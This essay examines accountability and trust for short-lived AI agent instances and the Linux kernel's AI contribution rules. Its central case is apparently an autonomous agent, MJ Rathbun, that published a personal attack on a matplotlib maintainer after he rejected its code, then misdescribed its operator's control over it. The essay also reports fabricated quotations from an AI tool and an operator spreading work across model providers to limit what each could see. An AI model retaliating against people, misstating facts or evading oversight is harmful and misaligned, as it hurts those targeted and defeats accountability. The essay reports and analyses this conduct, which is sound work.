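# Accountability, reputation and relational trust without persistent individual workers

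## What accountability, reputation and trust ask of a worker

Organizations depend on people whose work they cannot watch in full, so they hold workers accountable, keep records of how workers have behaved, and let trust build between people who deal with each other often. These practices assume that the worker is one continuing person, and artificial intelligence has begun to make that assumption less reliable. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each agent at work is an instance, one running copy of the model with its own context, which is the set of instructions, messages and results available to it. The instance usually ends when its task ends.

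Suppose an employee in a purchasing department misreads a supplier's form and orders 400 boxes of a part when the company needed 400 pieces. The next morning her manager asks how it happened, and she remembers that the form gave no unit and says so. The manager may reprimand her, stop giving her large orders for a while, or conclude that anyone would have misread the form. Her colleagues hear about the mistake, and she will check the unit on every form from then on. Now suppose an AI agent instance places the same order, finishes its other tasks, and ends within the hour. The company loses the same amount of money, but a manager who opens a new session with the same model reaches another copy, which has no memory of the order, and a reprimand to that copy has no effect after the session closes.

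### Accountability and blame

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be a person or an organization, and the forum may be a manager, court, parliament, auditor or journalist. People often use "accountability" more loosely, as general praise for institutions, and Bovens compared the word in that use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given European Union body was accountable at all.

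Bovens's definition treats transparency as an aid to accountability but not as sufficient for it, because an agency can publish its files without any particular forum ever examining them. Scholars have disputed whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, separates a duty to account from a voluntary release of information. He prefers the word "consequences" because it also covers rewards, the discomfort of answering in front of television cameras, and penalties that come from outside the forum. For instance, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but their findings reach a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

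The purchasing clerk meets every part of this definition. A running instance meets some of it, since a supervisor can question, correct and stop it. After the instance ends, the forum may still be able to learn from a log what it did. A new instance that receives the log can write an explanation, which may well be right, but it is a copy interpreting the log of work it did not do. The forum can no longer impose consequences on the instance that did the work.

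Blame is narrower than accountability. It is the judgment that a particular actor is at fault for a particular outcome, and to what degree. Blame was hard to assign in large organizations long before AI. Many people handle a policy, and committee members who add a rule of their own have often moved on before anyone can see that the rule does not work. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the whole organization responsible, or the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can make any one member answer for everyone. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most adequate morally. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, he would not judge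 an official who ordered secret accounts the same way as a statistician who only processed data.

Individual blame of that kind has no effect on an instance that has ended. A log may show exactly which instance placed the bad order, but that finding is useful only if it leads to something that still exists. A human official who has moved on can still be held to account. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, who had to answer allegations of corruption and nepotism in a Belgian criminal court and at the European Court of Justice.

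Making the whole group answer fits software better than it fits people, for whom Bovens finds it hard to square with modern moral intuitions. A model version is a named release of a particular set of trained weights, the numbers that are set in training and largely determine how the model responds. If a company stops using a version after one instance places a bad order, it also drops every instance that ordered correctly. That would be unjust among human colleagues, because they differ, but instances of one version share the weights that may have produced the error.

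### Reputation and relational trust

A reputation is a shared record of past conduct that others use to decide how to deal with an actor. *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science* (Bigley and Pearce, 1998), a review of research on trust, summarizes the sociologist James Coleman's analysis of diamond dealers in London and New York, who make deals worth large sums on a spoken agreement alone. They can do so only because each belongs to a close community that passes word of a dealer's conduct to everyone the dealer relies on for future business.

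Trust is a state of mind in the person who relies on someone else. In *Not So Different After All*, a cross-disciplinary review, Rousseau and colleagues (1998) define it as "the intention to accept vulnerability" based on good expectations about another's intentions or behavior. It arises only where there is risk and one party depends on the other. Rousseau and colleagues distinguish trust based on deterrence, a calculation of gains and losses, institutions, and the relationship itself. Two parties build relational trust through repeated dealings with each other. Its scope depends on their history, so a manager may trust a clerk with orders but not with negotiations.

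Unlike a reputation, which a stranger can look up, relational trust exists only between the two people who built it. It also saves them effort. Bigley and Pearce cite the psychologist John Holmes's suggestion that a trusting relationship can be recognized by the absence of active appraisal, meaning that the partners have stopped checking on each other. A manager who has worked with the same clerk for ten years justifiably reads her orders less closely.

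Researchers disagree about what relational trust consists of. Coleman and the sociologist Diego Gambetta treat trust as something like a bet, in which one party estimates how likely the other is to behave well. On that view, a model version's long record of good work could justify trust in its next instance. Others hold that trust in continuing relationships is partly emotional. Daniel McAllister's research on managers and professionals distinguished trust based on judgments of competence and reliability from trust based on emotional bonds, and suggested that the bonds grow out of the judgments. If relational trust includes a bond between two continuing parties, a discarded instance cannot be one of those parties, however good its version's record.

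However, people can trust each other without being acquainted. In a 1986 work on how the American economy came to support trade among strangers, the sociologist Lynne Zucker identified three sources of trust: past dealings, personal characteristics such as family or background, and institutions such as professions, regulations and laws. Bigley and Pearce explain the institutional source through bureaucracy, because written rules and a formal hierarchy give people common expectations when business has grown too large for everyone to know each other. In research with Imre Branyiczki, they found that more bureaucratic practices were associated with more trust among the people involved.

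Past dealings are still hard to replace. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty*, a later article that Zucker co-wrote, compared the three sources of trust using a survey of 392 relationships between buying and selling firms, and found that high uncertainty favors trust built through past dealings. New AI agents involve high uncertainty, and an instance has no past dealings of its own. Trust in it can rest on its version's past, on its maker's name (which works somewhat like family background), or on institutions that can be built around it, but all of these are outside the instance.

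### Two uses of a record

A record of past conduct can serve two functions. Its information function is to help others predict what an actor will do next. Its incentive function is to encourage good conduct and discourage bad conduct, because the actor knows that others will see the record. *How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) makes much the same distinction with an older pair of terms: the shadow of the past, which is reputation from earlier work, and the shadow of the future, which is the prospect of meeting again.

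With human workers one record usually does both jobs, so employers seldom need to tell them apart. They separate easily elsewhere. The repair history of a car model is a good guide to the next car off the line, and it gives the car no reason to run well. (It may give the manufacturer one.)

A small calculation shows what the incentive function needs. Let honest work earn a worker 10 per task. Cheating earns 50 once, after which the client finds out and ends the relationship. After each honest task there is a probability d that the client has a further task to offer. A worker who stays honest can then expect

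10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

The worker does at least as well by being honest if the expected total from honest work is at least 50, the gain from cheating. This requires d to be at least 0.8. When d is 0.8, the worker can expect five tasks, worth 50 in total. If d is 0.5, honest work brings in only 20, so cheating is the better choice. If the gain from cheating rises to 200, d must be at least 0.95.

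The calculation assumes that the client always discovers the cheating. If the client instead discovers each act of cheating with probability p, and the relationship can continue when it goes undiscovered, a habitual cheat expects to earn 50/(1 − d(1 − p)). Honesty is then worthwhile only if p is at least 4(1 − d)/d. With d at 0.9, the client has to catch at least 44 percent of the cheating. With d at 0.8, it has to catch all of it. A longer future can therefore make up for some weakness in detection.

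In *Collaboration Structure and Information Dilemmas in Biotechnology*, Zucker, Darby and colleagues (1995) found that scientists with valuable discoveries to protect mostly chose collaborators from their own organization. They argue that the prospect of further exchange within an organization aligns people's incentives, and that third parties there can monitor and enforce.

An instance that ends with its task has d = 0. Honest work is worth 10 to it and cheating 50, and no later record can change that. The example also assumes an actor that cares about its earnings, and whether a language model does is a separate question. But the payments normally go to someone else. The operator is the person or organization that starts an agent and can stop it, and the principal is the one on whose behalf the agent acts. They are often the same. If the operator collects the 10 or the 50, the relevant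 d is the chance that the operator will want to deal with this client again, which may be close to 1 even though each of its instances lasts less than an hour.

The information function does not need d. Suppose a company has run 1,000 instances of one version on purchase orders, and 30 of them got the unit wrong. The company can reasonably forecast an error rate of about 3 percent for the next instance, provided that the instructions and orders resemble the earlier ones. In one respect this is a better basis for prediction than a company has with people, since it could never observe one clerk in a thousand parallel careers. The weights also stay the same after a mistake, so the next instance is exactly as likely to err as the last one unless somebody changes something. The human clerk who ordered 400 boxes, by contrast, is now probably the person in her department least likely to do it again.

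### What remains when an instance ends

A record can attach to any of several things that can outlast an instance, including the configuration and stored memory. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an agent's behavior: instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. Stored memory is the part of the configuration that carries over from earlier tasks, as notes or files that one instance writes and a later one reads.

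| What remains | What its record helps to predict | Where consequences can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How other instances of the same version tend to behave | On no one directly; the developer can retrain or withdraw the version |
| Configuration | How instances with the same setup behave, until someone edits it | On no one directly; the operator can rewrite it |
| Stored memory | What a later instance will have to go on from earlier tasks | On no one directly; the operator can correct or delete it |
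| Account | Little by itself, since the operator can change the model behind it | On the account, which can lose access or standing |
| Operator | How carefully this operator sets up and supervises agents | On a person or organization that can answer questions, pay, and lose business |
| Developer | The general quality of the company's models | On a company, though one remote from the single task |

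In a human employee, the counterparts of these layers, such as habits, memory, name and bank account, stay together, so an employer doesn't have to decide which of them to reprimand. In an agent, each layer can change without the others. An operator can move an account from one model version to another overnight, and the account will still display the ratings that the old version earned. Two operators can run the same weights under instructions so different that one agent's record is weak evidence about the other.

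Stored memory is the closest thing an instance has to a past. If someone, or the instance that placed the order, writes down that this supplier sells by the box, the next instance can read the note and avoid the mistake, much as a worker can learn from a handover note between shifts. But reading the note does not make an instance answerable for what its predecessor did, and anyone with access can copy the note to a hundred instances or delete it.

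Weights, configuration and stored memory help predict behavior, but they cannot be penalized. An account is a weak guide to what the next instance will do. Closing a valuable account hurts its operator, but an operator who can open another for almost nothing can abandon a bad record. Only the operator and the developer can take part in accountability as Bovens defines it, because only they can be obliged to explain and have something to lose. Both are often firms, and a firm can keep a good reputation after the people who earned it have left. *Trust Beyond Borders*, an article on European medicines regulation, describes how trust between organizations can extend to new members who had no part in the original dealings.

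### Swift trust in temporary teams

People in film crews and project teams have long worked well with colleagues they had never met and might not meet again. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, used the term "swift trust" for the confidence that lets such groups function from the first day. Members have no time to learn about each other through experience, so they judge quickly from whatever information they have.

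Meyerson and colleagues proposed that this trust forms faster when people deal with each other as holders of roles rather than as individuals. A camera operator can rely on a gaffer, the head of lighting, because both know what a gaffer does. Inconsistent behavior or blurred roles damage trust, and moderate dependence among the members helps it more than very low or very high dependence. They also proposed that this trust forms faster in a small labor pool, where workers are more vulnerable to one another. People in a small pool will probably meet again and meet others who have heard about them.

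The teams are therefore less temporary than they look. *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (Bechky, 2006), a study of film projects, rejects the usual view that they are short-lived and unstable. The crew breaks up, but the system of roles and the people who fill them continue from one production to the next.

An instance can have a role as clear as any on a film set, since its operator can write the role into its instructions, but it does not carry a reputation of its own to another job. How much this matters depends partly on whether role or reputation does more to support trust in human teams, which Kroeger and colleagues tried to measure. They surveyed 172 project managers, most of whom they approached through a professional association, about the early stages of their last completed project. The managers rated their trust in their teammates' ability, integrity and benevolence, along with seven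 possible grounds for that trust.

Only clear roles and the prospect of working together again predicted all three kinds of trust. Role clarity was the stronger predictor of trust in ability, with a regression coefficient of 0.50 against 0.29 for future work. Future work was the stronger predictor of trust in benevolence, at 0.43 against 0.24 for role clarity. Reputation from earlier projects predicted only trust in ability, and weakly (0.16). Certificates and memberships of professional bodies did not predict any of the three once the other factors were in the model. These associations come from one survey of people's memories of finished projects and do not establish causation.

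If the pattern holds more widely, it suggests that swift trust in ability could extend to AI agents. This trust depends on roles and, to a lesser degree, on past performance, and a model version can have both. Trust in another's goodwill depends more on a shared future, which the instance does not have. Swift trust also does not become relational trust just because time passes. Robert and colleagues (2009) argue in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* that trust formed before people interact and trust formed through interaction arise by fundamentally different processes. A user who meets a new instance every morning may repeat the first process indefinitely without starting the second, unless something else stays constant enough for the user to get to know.

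Kroeger and colleagues conclude that most of the work of creating swift trust happens before the team meets, when somebody picks members from the right networks and gives them roles that fit together. An agent's operator has the same job when choosing a version and writing its instructions. But a film producer can choose a gaffer who hopes to work in the same town next year, while the operator has no such candidates and is usually the only party on its side of the deal who expects to meet the client again.

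## The matplotlib incident: harm by an agent with no known operator

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and for most of a week nobody knew whose agent it was. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. It has around 130 million downloads a month, according to *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The agent went by MJ Rathbun. It had more continuity than the instance in the purchasing example, since it kept an account, a blog and notes from one session to the next, but no one could connect any of these to a person.

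### From pull request to attack

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib's code by opening a pull request on the hosting site GitHub, which a maintainer then merges or closes. On February 10 the agent opened a pull request under the account name crabby-rathbun. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* reproduces the request, which proposed replacing one function for stacking arrays with a faster equivalent wherever the swap was safe. In the project's own benchmarks, the faster function took 24 to 36 percent less time, saving 7 to 9 millionths of a second per call.

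Shambaugh closed the request. The project had recently begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution, because its volunteers were receiving so much poor AI-generated code. Shambaugh also wanted to keep the task for beginners, as he explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the second of four blog posts about the affair. He had found the possible speed-up himself, and writing it up as an exercise took him longer than making the change would have. He did this to teach a newcomer who might stay, and he considered that effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

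The agent responded with a link to a new post on its own blog. Willison (2026) recorded this at the time in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a note that shares its title with Shambaugh's series. In about 1,100 words, the agent used Shambaugh's past contributions and public profiles to portray him as an insecure man guarding his influence out of ego and fear of competition. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

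Shambaugh asked people who ran similar agents to check whether this one was theirs. They could stay anonymous, but he asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. When Shambaugh published his third post, no one had come forward, and the agent was still submitting code to other projects.

### How the operator had set it up

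The operator came forward about six days after the attack, still anonymously, and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the same explanation. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a user give a language model a personality, goals and tools and leave it to work with little supervision. To keep personal data from leaking, the operator ran OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from their own files, with separate accounts for the agent. This setup also left outsiders with little information that could identify the operator.

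The operator also rotated between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company received only the requests sent to its own models. One company's model may have prepared the pull request while another's wrote the attack, in which case neither company would have seen both. GitHub could see the agent's public actions but not the instructions behind them. Because the weights changed while the name and notes stayed the same, even a perfect record of one model version's conduct would have been a poor guide to MJ Rathbun's behavior.

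The agent's continuity between sessions came from its configuration, especially a file named SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post. The file included the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and referred to the agent's files as its memory. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, not to leak private information and, in coarser words, not to behave badly towards people. None of the instructions called for an attack on anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safety training.

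### What the operator did and did not do

By the operator's account, the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to set reminders to check for mentions and reply to them, and to blog often so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. The operator's messages were mostly five or ten words long. They usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests.

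The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional". The statement did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

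Outsiders can check almost none of this because they don't have the agent's session logs or the operator's messages. The operator remains anonymous and could have invented the statement, the soul file or both. However, the agent had separately posted a version of the file that matched except for some missing lines at the end. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that no one can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

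Shambaugh had the agent's public GitHub activity, which showed 59 hours of continuous work from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack about eight hours in. He estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. These are the judgments of one well-informed person, who was also the victim. The activity record is strong evidence against a human posing as a machine. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent acted alone or the operator directed or approved the attack, because the operator could have typed a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours.

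Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the part of its configuration that mattered. OpenClaw's default soul file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Some lines have human-looking spelling mistakes, and others read like a model's prose. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator planted several lines, the agent added to them, and the operator then left the agent running because the public reaction was so interesting.

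### Who could be made to answer

Accountability in Bovens's sense begins with questions, and anyone could question this agent because it was still running and replied to comments on GitHub. In one reply it argued that an operator differs from a boss, because a human subordinate "can be corrected, retrained, or terminated" while an operator can do little except add a note to the prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can rewrite the configuration, change the model, take down a post or stop the program, which is more control than any employer has over an employee. In the same comment the agent also appeared to claim that it had deployed itself, but Shambaugh advised against giving that claim much weight.

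The operator could have given a better explanation, since they had the messages and presumably the logs and the file's history. But no one could make them give it. They chose when to speak and what to release, and they left out the awkward matter of the six days. In Bovens's terms, the statement was only a voluntary release of information.

Many people judged the incident, but none of them had authority over the operator. The matplotlib maintainers could accept or reject the code. Commenters could take sides, but they could identify only one party to the dispute, the man whose reputation was at risk.

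The possible consequences fell mainly on the account. Maintainers could close its pull requests, and GitHub could suspend it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account because it was part of the public record of the incident. The account soon went inactive. The operator lost a name that, as far as anyone knows, they had never told their friends or employer about, and could start again under another.

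A second incident that week shows how the same relation works when the actor can be identified. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After he complained publicly, the site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh thought the correction was too vague, but he said the system had worked, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the publication had credibility to win back. Professions have even more power to hold their members accountable. *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, an article in *Actuarial Review*, a magazine written by volunteer actuaries, suggests that if agents began sitting actuarial exams, the profession would probably be quick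 to identify and discipline whoever had created them. It could do so because people have to join under their own names, which GitHub does not require for an account.

### Suing the operator

Defamation is the natural legal claim for an attack of this kind. In the United States, a plaintiff must prove a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to someone else, fault, and damages. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that this framework presumes an identifiable human speaker. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably opinion rather than fact, though he also found factual errors in the agent's posts. Damages might also be hard to prove, partly because he defended himself so quickly and well.

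A claim against the company behind the model looks weaker. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had invented an allegation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the output would not have taken it as fact. That reasoning fits a private chat much better than a public blog post that persuaded many of its readers. But Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. A plaintiff in Shambaugh's position would have the same difficulty, and would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post.

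That leaves the operator, who could not use "the agent did it" as a defense in California. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, about six weeks before the attack. The law, now section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Someone who configures an agent and sets it running has plainly used it, so in a California case the operator could not rely on not knowing why MJ Rathbun posted the attack.

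The law removes only the autonomy defense, and the plaintiff must still prove everything else. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but the enacted text preserves most of the arguments TechNet feared losing. The California Legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested the autonomy defense. It names defamatory content as a case where a defendant might try that defense.

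Under the same analysis, a negligence claim involving AI would require that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm that resulted in damages. To argue breach in the MJ Rathbun case, a plaintiff could point to the agent's combative personality file, its standing instructions to blog and reply without asking, and the operator's failure to read anything in advance. The operator could answer that nobody would have foreseen a personal attack from so mild a configuration. That answer has some force for the first day but very little for the other five, because by then the operator had heard about the reaction and left the agent running.

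Some lawyers expect courts to look at the set-up in this way. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* says that under Canadian law a user might be liable for the roles and objectives given to an agent, or for failing to add safeguards. HIIG similarly distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful ones, and thinks the second may suit cases where no human chose the words.

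### Why the employer's rule fits badly

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is usually liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. The rule would help a plaintiff here because blogging and answering comments were clearly part of the agent's assigned work, and the plaintiff would not have to prove that the operator was careless. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cites such rules among its reasons for expecting the humans and companies behind an agent to be held accountable.

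O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as defamation or negligence. A tort breaches a legal duty, and the law places duties on persons. An AI agent is not a person and has no legal duty to breach, so it cannot commit a tort for which the rule would make its operator liable.

O'Keefe considers two ways around this. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort and treat the agent's act accordingly, or the law could place real duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. O'Keefe prefers real duties, mainly because future agents will do things that no human could do, such as delegating work to copies of themselves or erasing their own memory, and judges would struggle to find the human equivalent. This objection hardly applies to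 MJ Rathbun, because people also write spiteful articles about each other and a court could easily compare the agent's article with theirs.

A court would still need a way to handle the agent's state of mind, because fault in defamation can depend on whether the speaker knew a statement was false. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Under both this argument and O'Keefe's proposal, the operator rather than the agent would be liable for damages, unless the law gave agents a legal entity with its own assets, as proposals for an algorithmic corporation would.

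### When several firms' agents share a task

MJ Rathbun was one agent with one operator. Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent divides a task and passes the parts to other agents, often from different firms. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, describes a case in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's, which calls on company Z's, and the interaction among the three causes harm. No human chose that combination. The employer's rule applies when a principal authorized the act, but here the act can't be traced back to a principal's authorization. Product liability law has rules for makers of component parts, but they are designed for products whose parts someone selected in advance.

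Srinivasan also argues that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defense. On a plain reading, all of them do if each developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. Dividing the damages among them is harder. The statute lets each company point to the fault of the others, and without a record of what passed from agent to agent, a court has no evidence to decide between them. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, a verifiable identifier for every agent, and rules on who pays, perhaps starting from a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent does. Gaps also remain at the model level, and Rossini (2026), in the December article *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds them especially serious for model developers.

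### Adequate law, or a missing defendant

Many lawyers would see nothing fundamentally new in the matplotlib case, because the law has long dealt with people who set a machine going that then injures someone. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes, and he sees no reason to excuse it when it uses software instead. On this view, AB 316 and ordinary negligence law are enough, or nearly enough, once the operator is in court.

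Shambaugh argues that liability is of no use to a victim who cannot name a defendant, so he wants rules for identifying agents and tracing their owners, and duties on platforms to enforce those rules. Even the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which lets electronic agents form binding contracts, applies only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people suppose. If the operator did order it, one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people.

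A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an attack does $20,000 of harm and a court would award the full amount against any identified operator. If victims identify one operator in twenty, operators can expect to pay an average of $1,000 per attack. AB 316 makes an award more likely once there is a defendant, but it does not help victims identify operators.

American courts let plaintiffs sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena a platform or internet provider for records that could identify the defendant, though they often require some evidence for the claim first. GitHub and the model companies may well have had records that led to MJ Rathbun's operator. But a lawsuit takes money and time, and some agents would leave fewer records, since an operator can run an open model on a home computer without involving a model company. The public learned what it knows about this operator because the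 operator decided to write in.

Judging by this case, finding the operator was a larger problem than the law's remaining gaps, which would have mattered only once the operator was found. Matplotlib's rule partly solves this problem by asking for a responsible human contact before the project accepts anything. The Linux kernel's developers also rely on human sign-off. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the project, but it could not apply to the agent's own blog, where the harm was done.

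## The Linux kernel: human sign-off and the model-version tag

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers and, in modified form, every Android phone. Thousands of people contribute to it, and most never meet the maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Like matplotlib, the project requires a responsible human for each change, but it has done so for two decades. In 2026 its developers extended that rule to AI-assisted code and also began recording the version of the model used. By November they had dropped the model's name from the record but still required the human's signature.

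### How a patch enters the kernel

A contributor proposes a change as a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove under a message explaining the reason. The contributor emails the patch, with a cover letter if it is part of a series, to a public mailing list where other developers comment on it. The maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel then applies the patch to their own copy of the code and sends it, along with other patches, to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what enters the main version.

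People who handle a patch add lines called tags to its message. The most important is "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. According to *Sign your work*, the kernel's guide to the practice, a person who adds this tag certifies that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. The full text of this certification is the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Signers also accept that the project will indefinitely keep a public record of the contribution that includes their names. The project takes no anonymous contributions.

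One of the patches that changed the AI rules shows how the tags build up. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote and signed it. Three other developers added "Reviewed-by" with their names. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, added his own sign-off when he applied the patch. Anyone who later objects to the change can quickly find all five people.

Contributors who sign the certificate certify their right to submit the code, but they don't promise that it works. Maintainers have always enforced quality separately, by questioning contributors and remembering whose patches caused trouble.

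### The rules of February 2026

The debate about AI tools began in earnest in June 2025, when the developer Sasha Levin gave a conference talk about a kernel patch he had generated with a language model, as Corbet (2025) reported on the news site LWN. At their annual summit in Tokyo later that year, the project's leading maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin wrote these points into a documentation patch. Torvalds merged it on February 10, 2026, as the policy file's *History log* records, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

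Under *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy in the Linux kernel documentation, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the certificate of origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the code. This last duty goes well beyond the old certificate, because a signer who used a model now answers for the quality of the code as well as for the right to submit it.

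The developers later added a procedure for assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix, test it, and state plainly whatever it could not test. It must never send anything itself. MJ Rathbun's operator had told their agent to do nearly the opposite and answer people without asking first.

### A tag for the model version

The second record was a separate tag, "Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION". The agent name meant the tool or framework, and the version meant the specific model. Contributors could add any specialized analysis programs they had used, but not ordinary tools such as editors. The example in the documentation named Claude 3 Opus and two code analysis programs. In spring 2026 Corbet also mentioned the requirement in the main guide to submitting patches, hoping more contributors would see it there. The guide warned that omitting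 the tag might impede a patch's acceptance.

The tag's stated purpose was to track the evolving role of AI in kernel development, but it could also help maintainers find bugs. Suppose a model version often releases a lock too early, which can corrupt data. A maintainer who traces a failure to a patch can already find out who signed it. With the model version named in the commit message, the maintainer could also search for every other patch that version helped write and check for the same mistake before it causes another failure.

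A version name still doesn't fully describe what produced the code. When developers first discussed a disclosure tag in July 2025, one person replied to the proposal that naming a tool reveals nothing about the prompt or context its user gave it. A year later, Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, made a similar point about the software around the model (quoted in Mauro Carvalho Chehab, 2026). In the terms used earlier, the tag recorded the model version and a small part of the configuration, but not the instance.

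### The arguments of July

In a patch posted for comment on July 1, 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He complained that the kernel's permanent history now worked like "a free advertising platform for a bunch of AI companies", and he saw no use for the names, except perhaps for publishing statistics. He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignored it anyway, but he thought the short tag would at least warn reviewers to read carefully.

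The next day Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, though many tried to in good faith, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the data (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Laurent Pinchart replied that a separate guideline on generated content still asked contributors to disclose such tools, and that the AI policy should at least mention it.

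Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, opposed removing the tag. He did not care which model people named, or even whether they made the name up. He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected that a contributor had left out the tag, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". His approach requires the tag to show only whether a model was used, but it depends on a contributor who can be caught lying and will care about it afterwards.

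Most of the others wanted to know how the submitter had used the model. David Hildenbrand suggested adding a comment to the tag saying, for instance, that the model had translated the message, generated test cases, or written everything while the submitter had "no clue" what the patch did. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had already set up his agent to add labels such as "design", "codegen" and "tests". Such labels are more useful to a reviewer than a version number, because a patch whose author used a model only to fix the message's grammar needs different scrutiny from one that a model wrote in a single attempt.

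They are also harder to define. Boris Burkov listed seven degrees of help, from having a model write the whole patch to learning something from the AI summary in Google search results, and asked which of them required the tag. He had used it only for the first two, in which the model wrote the code. He thought that if people also used it for AI review or debugging help, almost every patch would carry the tag and it would mean nothing. Lorenzo Stoakes agreed that only the first two cases mattered, but he wanted to keep a standard tag because reviewers could spot it at once and search for it.

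Another developer asked submitters who use a program that gives the same output every time to include the script, so that reviewers could run it and confirm that it produces the patch. Reviewers usually can't check a language model's patch this way, because the model's output can vary between runs and the company that hosts it may withdraw the version. Brauner did mention the recent withdrawal of some models, but his concern was the tag's legal status.
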